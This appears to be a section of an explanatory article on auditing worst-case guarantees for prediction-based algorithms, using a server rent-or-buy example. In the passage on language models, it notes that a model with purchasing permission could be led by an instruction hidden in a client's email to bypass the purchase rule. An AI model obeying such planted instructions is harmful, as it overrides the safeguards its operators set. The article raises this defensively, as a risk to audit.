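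### Why guarantees don't simply combine

Many systems make decisions in several stages, each of which may have its own guarantee. Zhao and colleagues explain why these do not combine into a guarantee for the whole system. Each guarantee limits a stage's cost relative to the lowest possible cost of the task it receives, and an earlier stage may already have raised that lowest cost.

Suppose a cloud company assigns customers to data centres, then decides how many servers each centre needs, and finally schedules the work. Only the final bill counts, and the lowest possible bill is 100 at the start. A poor assignment of customers raises that minimum to 200, and a poor choice of server numbers doubles it again to 400. If the scheduler's guaranteed ratio is 3, the final bill may reach 1,200. The limit for the whole system is therefore 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 times the original minimum.

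This calculation doesn't use the earlier stages' own ratios. The first stage might be perfect by its own measure, such as the distance between customers and data centres, and still double the cost of what follows. The company has to prove or measure each doubling separately. The scheduler's ratio must also hold for any tasks the earlier stages can produce, which may differ from those its designers expected.

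The system's guarantee is better when each stage has its own cost and the total cost is their sum. If the stages' lowest possible costs add up to no more than the lowest possible cost of the whole task, the system's ratio is no higher than the worst stage's. If they could add up to twice as much, the limit is twice the worst stage's ratio.

Smoothness can also be lost between stages. Zhao and colleagues can carry an error limit from one stage to the next only if a small change in the first output causes a proportionately small change in the next input. Our lender's cutoff breaks that condition, since a one-point error from 620 to 619 turns an approval into a refusal. A supplier could truthfully promise that small mistakes in the payment data cause only small mistakes in the score, but applicants near the cutoff could still be refused because of one.

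### Fallbacks and language models need their own proofs

Engineers often add a fallback that takes over when a predictor performs badly, but this does not ensure robustness, because a fallback can act only on observable costs and reversible decisions. Suppose the server firm trusts its forecasts fully and adds a rule to ignore them once it has wasted 50. If it buys servers for 100 on day one and the project ends after five days, the firm has paid 20 times the minimum, and the rule takes effect too late to undo the purchase.

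Zhao and colleagues compare eight systems or types of system that use predictions. Seven have test results or practical safeguards but no proven limit on how badly they can perform. One of the seven, Autopilot, sets computing resources based on observed workloads and restricts how fast those settings can change. This restriction may well prevent accidents, but nobody has derived a competitive ratio from it.

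Researchers can sometimes prove a worst-case guarantee for a system after it is built. LRB, which predicts which pages a server should keep in fast memory, has no such guarantee of its own. Other researchers added a protective layer called Guard and proved a limit on the number of fetches the combination makes. With room for 1,000 pages, it makes on average at most about 17 times as many fetches as the lowest possible number. The proof depends on details of how LRB chooses pages, so an engineer can't assume that Guard would protect a different kind of system.

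Language models pose a further difficulty because they produce text, while the theorems require a number, a ranking or some other defined object. If the server firm asks a language model to read a client's emails and forecast the project's length, other software must turn the answer into a number of days. The rent-or-buy limit then holds, because it covers every number. The limit fails if the software stops working when the answer is "probably until spring". It also fails if the model has permission to buy servers itself, since an instruction hidden in an email could make it bypass the rule.

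Auditors have more to check when a guarantee depends on the quality of the advice. Shen and colleagues' rule, for example, needs a calibrated probability, so the firm can't simply use the probability a language model assigns to its words. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of data streams whose theorem assumes a predictor that can identify the most frequent items. The experiments used ChatGPT and Gemini as that predictor, but good results on the tested streams don't prove that either model meets the assumption on other streams.

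### How to audit a claimed guarantee

An auditor who hears that a system has "provable worst-case performance" should get the theorem and compare it with the system in use. For the server firm, the main checks would be:

| What to check | Question to answer | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which costs does the limit cover? | It leaves out the price of forecasts and the cost of outages |
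| Benchmark | What does the theorem compare those costs with? | "Near-optimal" means close to the best of ten poor advisers |
| Assumptions | Do they hold for this firm? | The theorem assumes a fixed daily rent, but the rent rises after two months |
| λ | Who set it, and on what evidence? | The firm relied on a claimed accuracy of 99%, and an audit finds 80% |
| Code | Does the software do what the theorem describes? | It waits for a manager's approval before buying |

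The auditor should also ask whether the limit applies to every project or only to an average over random choices.

Some of the code is easy to test. With λ = 0.5 and a purchase price of 100, a forecast of 100 days should make the software buy on day 50, and a forecast of 99 should make it wait until day 200. The auditor should then try a blank, a negative number and a forecast of a billion days, because the proof covers bad forecasts but not software that crashes on them.

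Auditors also need to check how the software defines λ, because Zhao and colleagues point out that papers define it differently. If an engineer enters 0.1 to express very little trust but the software treats small values as high trust, the worst-case ratio will be 11. The correct setting would have been 0.9, which gives a worst case of about 2.1. This is the same kind of mistake as the swapped formulas in the Dutch reoffending score, and one worked example would reveal it.

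Some engineering changes that seem harmless can also depart from a theorem. Rutten and colleagues' general algorithm needs a record of all past predictions, and they prove that an algorithm without memory cannot benefit from predictions in that setting. A programmer who kept only the latest prediction to save storage would no longer be running the algorithm that the proof covers.

People can break the guarantee too. If a manager keeps postponing the purchase due on day 50 because the project seems about to end, the firm could pay rent for years. The auditor should therefore compare the dates the firm bought servers with the dates the rule required.
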